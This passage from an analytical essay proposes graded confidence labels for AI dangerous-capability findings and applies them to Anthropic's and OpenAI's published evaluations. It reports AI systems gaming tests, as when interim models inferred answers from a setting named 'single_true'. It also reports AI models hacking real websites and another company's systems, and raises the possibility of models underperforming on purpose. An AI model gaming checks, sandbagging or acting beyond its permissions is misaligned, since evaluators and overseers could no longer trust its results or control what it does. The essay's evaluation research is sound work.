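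The biology chapter is less clear. Anthropic set "benchmarks of notable capability" for its automated tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed at least one of these benchmarks on each of the two tests relevant to CB-2. Anthropic describes the tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. If success on a test is necessary for the dangerous ability, failure can help rule the ability out. Passing doesn't show that the model has the ability, but the test can then no longer support a negative conclusion.

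The CB-2 conclusion therefore depended on weaknesses that experts noticed while working with the model, such as a lack of novel ideas and poor strategic judgment. Anthropic called these disqualifying, which implies that a model without them might cross the threshold. It did not say how many would have to disappear, or how much the model would have to improve.

STREAM would not have fully solved this problem, because its first version excludes red teaming and uplift studies. As models reach the top of the benchmarks, developers rely more on expert judgment, and the standard does not yet require them to name a falsifying result for this kind of evidence.

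### The complaint that the evidence doesn't support the claims

Critics in 2025 argued that companies published test results and reassuring conclusions without explaining how the results led to the conclusions. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. On three of its four biology tests, o3 had matched or outperformed human experts, but OpenAI did not explain what result would have led it to conclude that o3 could already give novices that help.

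Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for strong biological safeguards and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison is weak evidence of safety, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities, and a somewhat weaker model might have them too. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one set of biology tests was too saturated to rule anything out. It later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the threshold on those tests, without mentioning its earlier view.

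The critics also thought that companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 in METR's tests. Anthropic answered that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why.

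The arguments in these examples are weak, but their conclusions may still be true. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's tests had therefore not established that its model had no dangerous cyber abilities, although that conclusion was right and even the critics accepted it.

METR reached a similar verdict when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

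Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such surveys were difficult to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, METR thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous.

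METR published two versions of its review. The original assessed the report METR received, and the updated version accounted for revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make before publishing its own update. These expected revisions were, in effect, Anthropic's response to the criticism. METR recommended the original to readers and promised another review if the final changes materially affected its opinions. By August, Anthropic had changed its rating of this risk to "low".

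The two versions show why anyone checking a conclusion later has to specify which evidence they are grading. Someone who scored the February conclusion only by what happened next might count it as a success, although METR thought the original evidence could not support it. The 1999 criteria avoid part of this problem by tying each label to the findings a physician has at the time. A diagnosis that later proves correct does not become definitive as of the first visit.

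METR agreed with Anthropic partly because of its own later tests of Opus 4.6 and partly because there were no public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The strength of the second reason depends on how likely the public would be to learn of such automation, and a company whose model had begun to automate its research might prefer not to announce it.

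## What would count as later confirmation of a capability finding?

A physician can check a suspected diagnosis of X-linked agammaglobulinemia by testing for a BTK mutation or following how the illness develops. There is no single equivalent of either check for an AI model. To see whether a finding has held up, researchers could retest the model with better methods, run a trial with human users, ask an outside team to repeat the work, or watch what people do with the model after release. All four are better at confirming that a capability is present than that it is absent.

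### Presence is easier to confirm than absence

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a well-protected computer has that ability, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it. In one of their examples, the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, went from 5% on a set of Meta's cybersecurity tasks to 71% on a single attempt with new software around it, and to 100% with repeated attempts.

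A pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability passes a test half the time, a model without it seems to pass 2% of the time, and an evaluator initially thinks the ability is 50% likely. A pass raises the evaluator's estimate to 96%, but a failure lowers it only to 34%. If better elicitation made capable models pass 90% of the time, a failure would lower the estimate to 9%. The value of a negative result therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the testers tried to elicit the ability.

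A pass can also mislead. In one benchmark task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch for a known flaw in a browser component. Astra failed to exploit that flaw but recalled a different published one and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI thought such recall might have inflated Astra's perfect score on the benchmark. In a protein test, OpenAI did not tell models how many of five candidates would bind to a target. Some interim versions worked it out anyway because the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true".

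OpenAI's main demonstration of Astra's hacking ability nearly had a similar flaw. Astra compromised a copy of a widely used browser after 29 hours without expert guidance. Experts then found that this copy lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Only the later success is good evidence about hardened systems, so confirming a capability requires checking how the model succeeded as well as whether it did.

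For misuse, a team might be able to show that a model is useless to anyone with fewer resources than the testers had, though not that it is useless to everyone. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible in principle if testers have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without refusal training, but they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of it. Testers lose much of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. The approach also doesn't work for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

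### Four kinds of later evidence

The table gives a rough guide to what each kind of evidence can do. The times are estimates.

| Later evidence | What it can confirm | What it can overturn | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest of the same model with better elicitation | Presence; absence only for users with no better methods | Absence; presence if the first success had a flaw | Days to weeks |
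| Controlled trial with human users | Whether the model helps people like the participants | Either conclusion, for similar users and tasks | Months |
| Repeat by an outside evaluator | That a result does not depend on the developer's own set-up | Absence; presence if the outsiders find a flaw | Weeks, once they have access |
| Observed use or misuse | Presence | Absence | Months to years |

A retest is the quickest check, but the second team has to try something the original team did not, since reusing a method tends to repeat its mistakes. The team also has to check whether the scoring has changed, because a model could then get a different score for the same behavior. OpenAI, for example, improved the grading for one cybersecurity benchmark after finding that the public grading software could not accurately trace a model's exploit to the flaw behind it.

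Testing a model alone can't determine whether it has crossed a threshold that concerns what people can do with it, such as Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a 16-hour exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

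This suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. But all the teams had the model, so the exercise could not show how they would have done without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but that is their opinion. A controlled trial would provide a comparison, but nobody can ethically ask novices to make and use a real weapon, so the trial would need a harmless substitute. People could reasonably disagree about how well success at the substitute predicts success with a weapon. Trials also take a lot of work, and Anthropic may skip them for models that don't push the frontier.

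An outside team can test whether a result depends on the developer's own methods. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes giving the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware, without planting any flaws for it to find. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a database system, a browser component and a phone. The browser exploit would not have been enough for a full attack, because the test had switched off one of the browser's main protections. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

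OpenAI's Critical threshold is about hardened targets, so Irregular did not confirm OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached it. Irregular did not overturn the finding either, because OpenAI had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI let Astra search the web and run up to 64 subagents (AI agents working under it), while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The difference in setup might explain the results, or Irregular's targets may have been harder. Also, one of the two ways to meet the threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described expert-led successes against two.

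An outside review of a developer's reasoning can change the label a conclusion deserves without showing whether the conclusion is right. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR could find Anthropic's evidence inadequate and still agree with the conclusion.

Observed misuse is the most direct evidence of what attackers can do with a model, but it arrives late. A September threat intelligence report from Anthropic (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams to biological misuse. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but, with one exception, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models. The rarity of Fable and Mythos misuse in the report is weak evidence about what those models can do, because they were newer, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and Fable's safeguards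 block much of what an attacker would want.

Outsiders have even less to observe when a developer keeps a model to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Developers can miss incidents too. Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company did not learn of three incidents in which its AI hacked real websites during an evaluation until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

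For a finding that a model has a capability, the best reference standard is probably a success that an outside team reproduces on a realistic target. If the threshold concerns how much the model helps people, a controlled trial would be better. A finding that a model lacks a capability has no equivalent of the gene test. The strongest check possible is for a team with better methods to try to overturn the finding and fail. If nobody tries, the finding should count as unchecked, like a gene variant that no laboratory has reviewed.

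### What has to stay the same

A later test is a fair check on a capability finding only if it tests the same model. This can be hard to establish because developers test several versions during training. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that it had run all the evaluations in its risk section on the final version, but two pages later it explained that several of the weapons scores came from an earlier version without safeguards. OpenAI warned that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

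Small differences between versions may not matter. For three new biology tests, OpenAI reported results for both Astra and a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse. The helpful-only version did slightly worse on one test and slightly better on the other two, and neither version reached OpenAI's provisional threshold on any test. But a small difference could change the conclusion for a model close to a threshold, so a team should publish an identifier for the exact weights it tested and keep a copy for later checks.

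A retest should keep the original conclusion's assumption about the user, but it shouldn't have to use the same tools and prompts. If it did, better elicitation could never overturn a conclusion. A team might conclude, for example, that a model can't significantly help a science graduate who has six months, ordinary software and a budget of $50,000. A retester could then use any method available to such a person at the time of the conclusion. If a new tool appears later and makes the model dangerous, the team should record that the situation changed, not that the original conclusion was wrong.

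The threshold has to stay fixed as well. Anthropic's 2025 CBRN-3 threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A footnote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as significant help to people with basic scientific training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. The main text has "create/obtain and deploy", which is stricter because the model would have to help with both stages. The newer CB-1 threshold also uses "and", but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model could meet the footnote's definition and fall short of CB-1 without any change in its abilities.

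Developers may also have reasons to revise a threshold just as a model reaches it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify or otherwise get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to be equally flexible if a model seems dangerous but technically falls short. This may lead to sensible decisions, but it would invalidate a count of how many conclusions held up. Follow-up should therefore use the definition in force when the team published its conclusion, even if the company has since adopted a better one.

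Even with a fixed definition, evaluators can disagree about what a score means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators infer a capability from a benchmark score rather than measure it directly. They usually average the score over all questions. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, also accounts for each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, so two models with the same average can get different ability estimates. A team that switched methods at follow-up could reverse its conclusion without running any new tests, so it should choose the method in advance.

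### A follow-up period of six months

Six months after publication would be a reasonable time to check a conclusion. A month would be too short, because an outside team has to arrange access first, and a controlled trial needs participants and graders. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding about Astra in less than four weeks, but it had its own staff and full access to the model.

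A follow-up period of several years would create the problems that immunologists had with CVID. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within a few months of Mythos 5 and replaced its 2025 threshold for known weapons within sixteen months. The longer the wait, the more conclusions would concern models that hardly anyone uses and thresholds that no longer exist. Six months also fits existing practice, since Anthropic published comprehensive risk reports in February and August 2026 and could include follow-up results in future ones.

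The main objection to a six-month window is that elicitation keeps improving, so a negative conclusion could hold for six months and fail in the seventh, when someone finds a better method. The label would cover only the six months, just as the 1999 figures covered only twenty years. If anyone can download the weights, though, the developer can't withdraw the model, so a further check after a year would be worthwhile. Six months is also too short for much evidence of misuse to appear, so an absence of reported misuse shouldn't count as confirmation.

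Nobody has tried these rules, but three episodes from 2025 and 2026 show where they would work and where they would run into trouble.

### Astra in August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had decided this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

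Both statements are about Astra, but OpenAI did not identify the version behind either one, so it isn't clear that they are about the same weights. OpenAI attributed the September finding to more evidence and additional evaluations, which suggests a single continuing assessment. But it also said that during development it had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into that company's systems, and then continued smaller-scale work. It said it had also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

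If the weights were the same in August and September, better tests had strengthened the evidence, much as a gene test can turn possible XLA into definitive XLA. If the weights had changed, Astra may have become more capable. Either way, the August statement made no claim that the September finding could confirm. With graded labels, OpenAI could have published "Critical: possible" in August. The September finding was the first one that later evidence could overturn, and its six-month check would fall on 1 March 2027.

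The makers of the software that Astra attacked may provide some confirmation. OpenAI reported the flaws to them and withheld the product names, since some systems might still be vulnerable. Once the makers publish fixes, outsiders may be able to verify that the flaws were real and serious, but they would still have to rely on OpenAI's word that Astra found and exploited the flaws without expert help.

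### Known weapons since Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold for needing them. It could not say the same of Opus 4, which did clearly better on some weapons-related tests. Some outside red-teamers also thought Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic planned to keep evaluating the model and said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

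More than a year later, Anthropic still used similar language about newer models. In July 2026 it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it found the question hard to answer with full confidence for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the September assessment, noted that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help with known weapons, so its assessment focuses on whether they can replace or speed up experts.

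In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Good guidance doesn't prove that a novice could follow it successfully, which a controlled trial would test. But their conclusion is definite enough for later evidence to contradict.

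A six-month check on Opus 4, in November 2025, would have had no conclusion to confirm or overturn, because Anthropic had left open whether the model had reached the threshold. That was not necessarily a mistake. Anthropic explained that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. However, the safeguards may have made the question harder to answer from real-world use, because they block the conversations in which a novice would get the most dangerous help.

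The scheme would need a rule for cases where a developer reaches no conclusion, or a developer could avoid ever being wrong by never reaching one. One option is to record the finding as "possible" and, if the team reaches no firmer conclusion within six months, require it to publish what evidence is still missing. For Opus 4, the missing evidence might have been a trial with novices, and Anthropic could then have stated whether it planned to run one.

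### A risk rating that moved

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because it had become less certain. According to Mowshowitz, the company's individual claims about its models still supported "very low". Nobody had shown that an earlier conclusion about the models' capabilities was wrong.

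The rating had also failed to reflect changes in Anthropic's assessment before then. Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, so the label stayed the same even though the estimate had risen. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the risk label in the summary of the Claude Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low" to match a later section, though its estimate had not changed. Someone who collected ratings only from the summaries would have recorded a fall in risk that never happened.

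Only new evidence about a model's abilities should therefore count against a capability finding. By that rule, neither the June correction nor the August change would count as a failed finding. The risk rating could still reasonably rise when confidence falls, because the risk includes the chance that a reassuring conclusion is wrong. Mowshowitz would have chosen "low" even if he had broadly accepted all of Anthropic's claims.

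## What evidence should earn each label in a capability evaluation?

Conley and colleagues based most definitive diagnoses on a documented genetic fault, and weaker ones on all or some of a disorder's typical findings. In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent of a documented fault is a direct demonstration, in which the model does exactly what the threshold describes. The typical findings correspond to indirect signs, such as high scores on tests of the knowledge and skills the ability requires.

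The rules in this table are a new proposal based on that comparison, and nobody has tried them. They include a separate column for conclusions that a capability is absent, for which the 1999 criteria have no grades.

| Label | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive | The model does what the threshold describes under realistic conditions, and the team confirms that it did not use a shortcut | The model lacks something the ability requires, or fails at much easier tasks even after an outside team has tried to improve its performance |
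| Probable | The model shows every indirect sign the team listed beforehand, in at least two kinds of test | The model falls below the rule-out score on every test the team listed beforehand, over enough trials, and the same methods detect the ability in a model or person known to have it |
| Possible | The model shows some of the listed signs | The model falls below some of the rule-out scores, or experts find weaknesses that should prevent it from having the ability |
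| No label | A model without the ability could easily have got the same results | A model with the ability could easily have got the same results |

For now, the labels keep their 1999 thresholds for the chance of later confirmation, more than 98% for definitive and more than 85% for probable, but the period is six months instead of twenty years. Both percentages are assumptions, as they were in 1999. The team must also have tested the model that the conclusion is about, or a version so similar that the difference could not change the result. This requirement serves as an entry condition, like the inclusion criterion for a disorder.

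Evidence can support both conclusions, so a team may have enough to label both the presence and the absence of a capability "possible". The team should then publish both labels and say which conclusion it thinks is more likely.

Under the bottom row, developers would have to explain what they mean by "cannot rule out". If a developer has seen some of the listed signs, the finding is "present: possible". If its tests were too weak to show anything, for example because the model refused most of the questions, the finding gets no label. Anthropic's "inconclusive" result on harmful manipulation would probably become "present: possible", because the model's high scores are a sign of the ability.

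### When nobody can demonstrate the ability

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attack real software in an isolated laboratory, so they can reach a definitive finding. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that evaluators can't observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI. They can only use substitutes, such as checking whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test.

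Under the draft rules, a finding that a model has reached either of Anthropic's weapons thresholds can therefore earn at most "probable", the same limit as for a diagnosis of CVID. A controlled trial in which novices attempt a harmless substitute task would provide strong but indirect evidence. The top label is supposed to mean a chance of later confirmation above 98%, and nobody can check how well success at the substitute predicts success with a weapon. So the rules withhold that label even from a finding that every expert accepts, though a developer could object to this.

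The tests that show a capability is present may differ from the tests that show it is absent. Failing an exam in basic laboratory technique is evidence against expert-level ability, but passing it is little evidence for that ability, since many students would pass too.

### Why absence needs a margin

Safety researchers call the claim that a model can't do something an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example that GPT-2, an early language model, can't process audio, which follows from its architecture and training data. Because no prompt would change that, this kind of evidence should earn "absent: definitive". But it is rarely available for the abilities that worry developers, since a language model can at least attempt most tasks that involve text or code.

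More often, a team has to argue from poor test results, which better software around the model could later improve. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore argues that developers need to show a large margin of safety. The draft rules provide this margin by requiring the model to fail at much easier tasks. For example, a model that can't follow a student's laboratory protocol, even with expert prompting, is very unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist.

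Fewer models will meet this standard as AI improves. According to *Safety Cases*, systems that can automate half of cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, so developers would have no margin to demonstrate. Developers also can't test constantly, so they set warning levels some distance below the threshold, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A model that has crossed a warning level may still lack the ability, but it no longer has the margin that "definitive" requires.

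### What a run of failures can exclude

"Enough trials" has a precise meaning if each trial ends in success or failure. If a model succeeds with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, a team that has seen no success can exclude a success rate of p or more with 95% confidence. Excluding a success rate of 1% or more therefore takes at least 299 trials without a success.

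| Success rate to exclude | Trials needed, all failures |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |

The same formula gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) states it as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. After 100 failures, a success rate of nearly 3% is still plausible. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning in medicine to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that observing no adverse events does not show that the risk is zero.

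*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to eight public test sets, most of which measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to exclude a rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed to exclude a rate of 0.1%. So these test sets can support some negative conclusions, but not ones about rare events.

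The success rate a team needs to rule out depends on how many attempts a user could make. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. That is a serious concern in hacking, where attempts can take little time or money and the attacker can often tell when one has worked. It matters less if every attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

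A 95% confidence level also doesn't mean that the conclusion has a 95% chance of being right. Suppose an evaluator considers only two possibilities: the model succeeds 1% of the time, or it never succeeds. If both seemed equally likely at first, 299 failures reduce the chance that the model has the ability to about 5%. If the evaluator was initially 90% sure that the model had the ability, the chance is still about 31%. That leaves a 69% chance that the ability is absent, but "absent: probable" requires more than 85%. The number of trials is therefore only one of the conditions for that label.

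*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML workshop, 2026) sets out a fuller version of this method. A team chooses a maximum acceptable success rate, then tests whether the model's true rate is below it. The model can succeed occasionally and still pass, but the team then needs more trials. By the standard formula, a single success raises the number of trials needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 473.

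Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which the team checks the evidence as results come in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. A team using the ordinary formula can't simply stop early when the results look good, because that formula assumes that the number of trials doesn't depend on the results.

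Testing several capabilities creates more chances for false reassurance. One of the corrections Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the capabilities. A team testing five capabilities would allow a 1% error for each instead of 5%, and would need 459 failures with no successes per capability to rule out a 1% success rate.

A reanalysis of published evaluations found that several widely cited negative results rested on too few trials to meet the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The conclusions may still be right, but they would not earn the label "probable" under the draft rules.

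### What counts as a trial

The formula is easy to misuse because a team can count its trials in several ways. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial would require another expert to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

Even separate prompts may not be independent, since prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 299 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. The lowest success rate the team could rule out then rises from 1% to a little over 3%. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends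 a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the count of four refers to prompts. Readers can't work out how often an individual response was harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

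Using a better method can strengthen a negative finding more than running more trials. Kaur compares two hypothetical red-teaming methods, both of which appear to succeed 90% of the time when a model has the ability. When a model lacks the ability, the better method still appears to succeed 10% of the time, and the worse method 85%. One failed campaign with the better method reduces the odds that the model has the ability ninefold. Five failed campaigns with the worse method reduce the odds less than eightfold, because that method appears to succeed almost as often when the ability is absent as when it is present.

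Developers can't know which kind of method they have unless they test it on a model that has the ability. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and says that laboratories often build them but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. This is why the draft rules require a positive control for "absent: probable". The requirement will be hard to meet for a new threshold, since there may not yet be a model that has reached it. A human expert could sometimes take the model's place.

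### Only the tasks and methods that the team tried

The formula covers only the methods the team used. Another team with better software might succeed half the time, so even 299 failures don't set the kind of upper limit that Barnett and Thiergart consider unattainable.

The choice of tasks creates the same difficulty. Kaur shows that a perfect record on one set of prompts places no limit on the failure rate for another set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is only weak evidence against the benchmarks, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, and no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist for comparison.

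A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case even a long run of failures would show little about what it can do.

In May 2026, more than a hundred people from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document concludes that established methods can't provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks, and that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. If that is right, almost no evaluation of today's leading models should earn "absent: definitive", and "absent: probable" should apply only to a user with stated skills, tools and time.

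### Help with known weapons

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains enough detail to try the draft rules on two conclusions, though two careful graders could disagree about both:

| Conclusion about Mythos 5.1 | Stricter grader | More generous grader |
|---|---|---|
| It has reached CB-1 (help with known weapons) | Present: possible | Present: probable |
| It has not reached CB-2 (help with novel weapons) | Absent: possible | Absent: probable |

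For CB-1, the most concrete evidence comes from automated tests. Anthropic set a mark for each one, above which it considers a model's performance notable:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221 (expert average) |
| Design test with ten targets | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

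The model passed the mark on every test except the design test, where it scored far below even the lower of two levels of concern. A grader who counts all the tests would find some but not all of the expected signs, which earns the label "possible".

A more generous grader could leave out the design test. Anthropic plans to retire it because the company doubts that the results are good evidence of whether a design would work in reality. The scoring may reject some valid answers and accept some that would fail. Without that test, the model shows every sign on the list. Anthropic's human-run exercises, in which general biologists using the model nearly matched specialists, could count as the second kind of test that "probable" requires.

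The card's phrase "may cross the CB-1 threshold" is close to "possible", while the judgment in its summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" would need at least "probable".

The stricter grader has other reasons for caution. The score of 0.81 is so close to the cut-off that another set of runs might fall below it, and small changes to a test can move a score by more than that margin. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, but a rule with a fixed cut-off would treat 0.79 and 0.81 as different results. A team could avoid this by requiring the whole confidence interval to be above the cut-off.

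Most participants in the human-run exercises were also too highly trained to test the CB-1 threshold, which concerns people with only basic technical training. The general biologists had doctorates. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. This is a reason to doubt that results from trained biologists apply to novices. The strongest evidence missing from the card's chapter on weapons is a result from a controlled trial comparing novices with and without the model.

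"Possible" therefore seems the better label, mainly because of the missing trial. A grader who thinks the list should not include such a trial could still defend "probable".

### Help with novel weapons

The CB-2 conclusion is negative, so it falls under the rules for absence. Low scores on Anthropic's two automated tests for this threshold would have supported it, but Mythos 5.1 did not get low scores.

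One test involved modelling and designing biological sequences, and 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field had taken it since 2018. Anthropic ran the model eight times and set two thresholds: an average above the 75th percentile of human participants, and an average above the best of them. The model passed the first threshold on both main scores. On one of them it also passed the 90th percentile, and a single run beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched top performers on this kind of task, but did not report that its average had passed the second threshold.

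Graders could reasonably disagree about which mark to use as the rule-out score. If CB-2 ability requires only strong performance, the model has passed, and the test can't support a conclusion that the ability is absent. If it requires consistently beating the best human, falling short is some evidence that the model lacks the ability. That requirement would be demanding, though, because a specialist can be the best in the world at developing weapons without being the best at a two-hour design task.

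Outside reviewers of the published evidence suspected that this test had not drawn out the model's best performance. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had an allowance of one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50. The human participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimated that they had received two to ten times the model's resources.

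Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but Anthropic's own results also suggest that the model could do better than it did in the main test. In a second version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and its scores improved on every measure. These scores aren't comparable with the human scores, because the participants had not seen any earlier attempts.

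The case that the capability is absent therefore depends on the experts. None of them gave Mythos 5.1's help the top rating of 4, which stands for the insights of a world-leading expert. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. Two of the three chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0.

The outside reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. If ten experts counted as ten independent trials, the lack of any 4s would rule out only that 26% or more of such experts would give one. For the three chemists, the figure is 63%. The trials were also not fully independent, because the experts generally used the same early version of the model, and any weakness in it would have affected all their ratings.

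A small panel could still be enough if its members reliably recognise top-level help. If 80% of chemists would give a model with CB-2 ability a 4, the chance that none of three chemists would do so is less than 1%. If only 30% would, the chance is 34%. Anthropic did not report a positive control that would distinguish these cases. It could create one by having the same experts rate advice from a world-leading human specialist without telling them its source.

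The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. Besides the lack of novel ideas and poor strategic judgment, Anthropic listed as disqualifying weaknesses the misrepresentation of findings in the literature and poor judgment about how much detail a scientific task needs. Better prompts and software reduced these problems somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". A conclusion based on the lack of ideas is therefore stronger than one based on weaknesses that a skilled user could partly correct.

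Under the rules as written, this evidence earns "absent: possible". The experts found serious weaknesses, but the model passed at least one mark on each automated test, and there was no positive control. The more generous grader would argue for dropping the automated tests because they are now too easy to be informative. All the remaining evidence would then point towards absence, which could justify "probable" if the grader also accepted the experts' ratings without a control.

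The stricter grader might also add "present: possible", since the model matched top human performers on one test and helped general biologists nearly catch up with specialists. The published finding would then be "possible" for both presence and absence, with absence more likely. That is close to the "some uncertainty" in Anthropic's summary.

Chemistry and biology should probably have separate labels as well. The CB-2 threshold covers both kinds of weapon, but the automated tests covered only biology, and the three chemists' ratings ranged from useless to expert. A grader who looked at chemistry alone might not give any label.

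Most of these disagreements are about which tests belong on the list and which score counts as a failure, and a developer can settle both before testing begins. Someone still has to judge whether a weakness is serious enough to be disqualifying. Two people, at least one of them from outside the company, could then grade the evidence separately, and the developer could publish both labels.

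## How many conclusions must be followed up to test the labels?

Following up 149 definitive conclusions and finding no reversals would show, with 95% confidence, that more than 98% of such conclusions last. If only 98% lasted, the chance that all 149 would stand is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. For the 85% attached to "probable", 19 conclusions with no reversals are enough.

A single reversal doesn't disprove either claim, but it makes the test longer:

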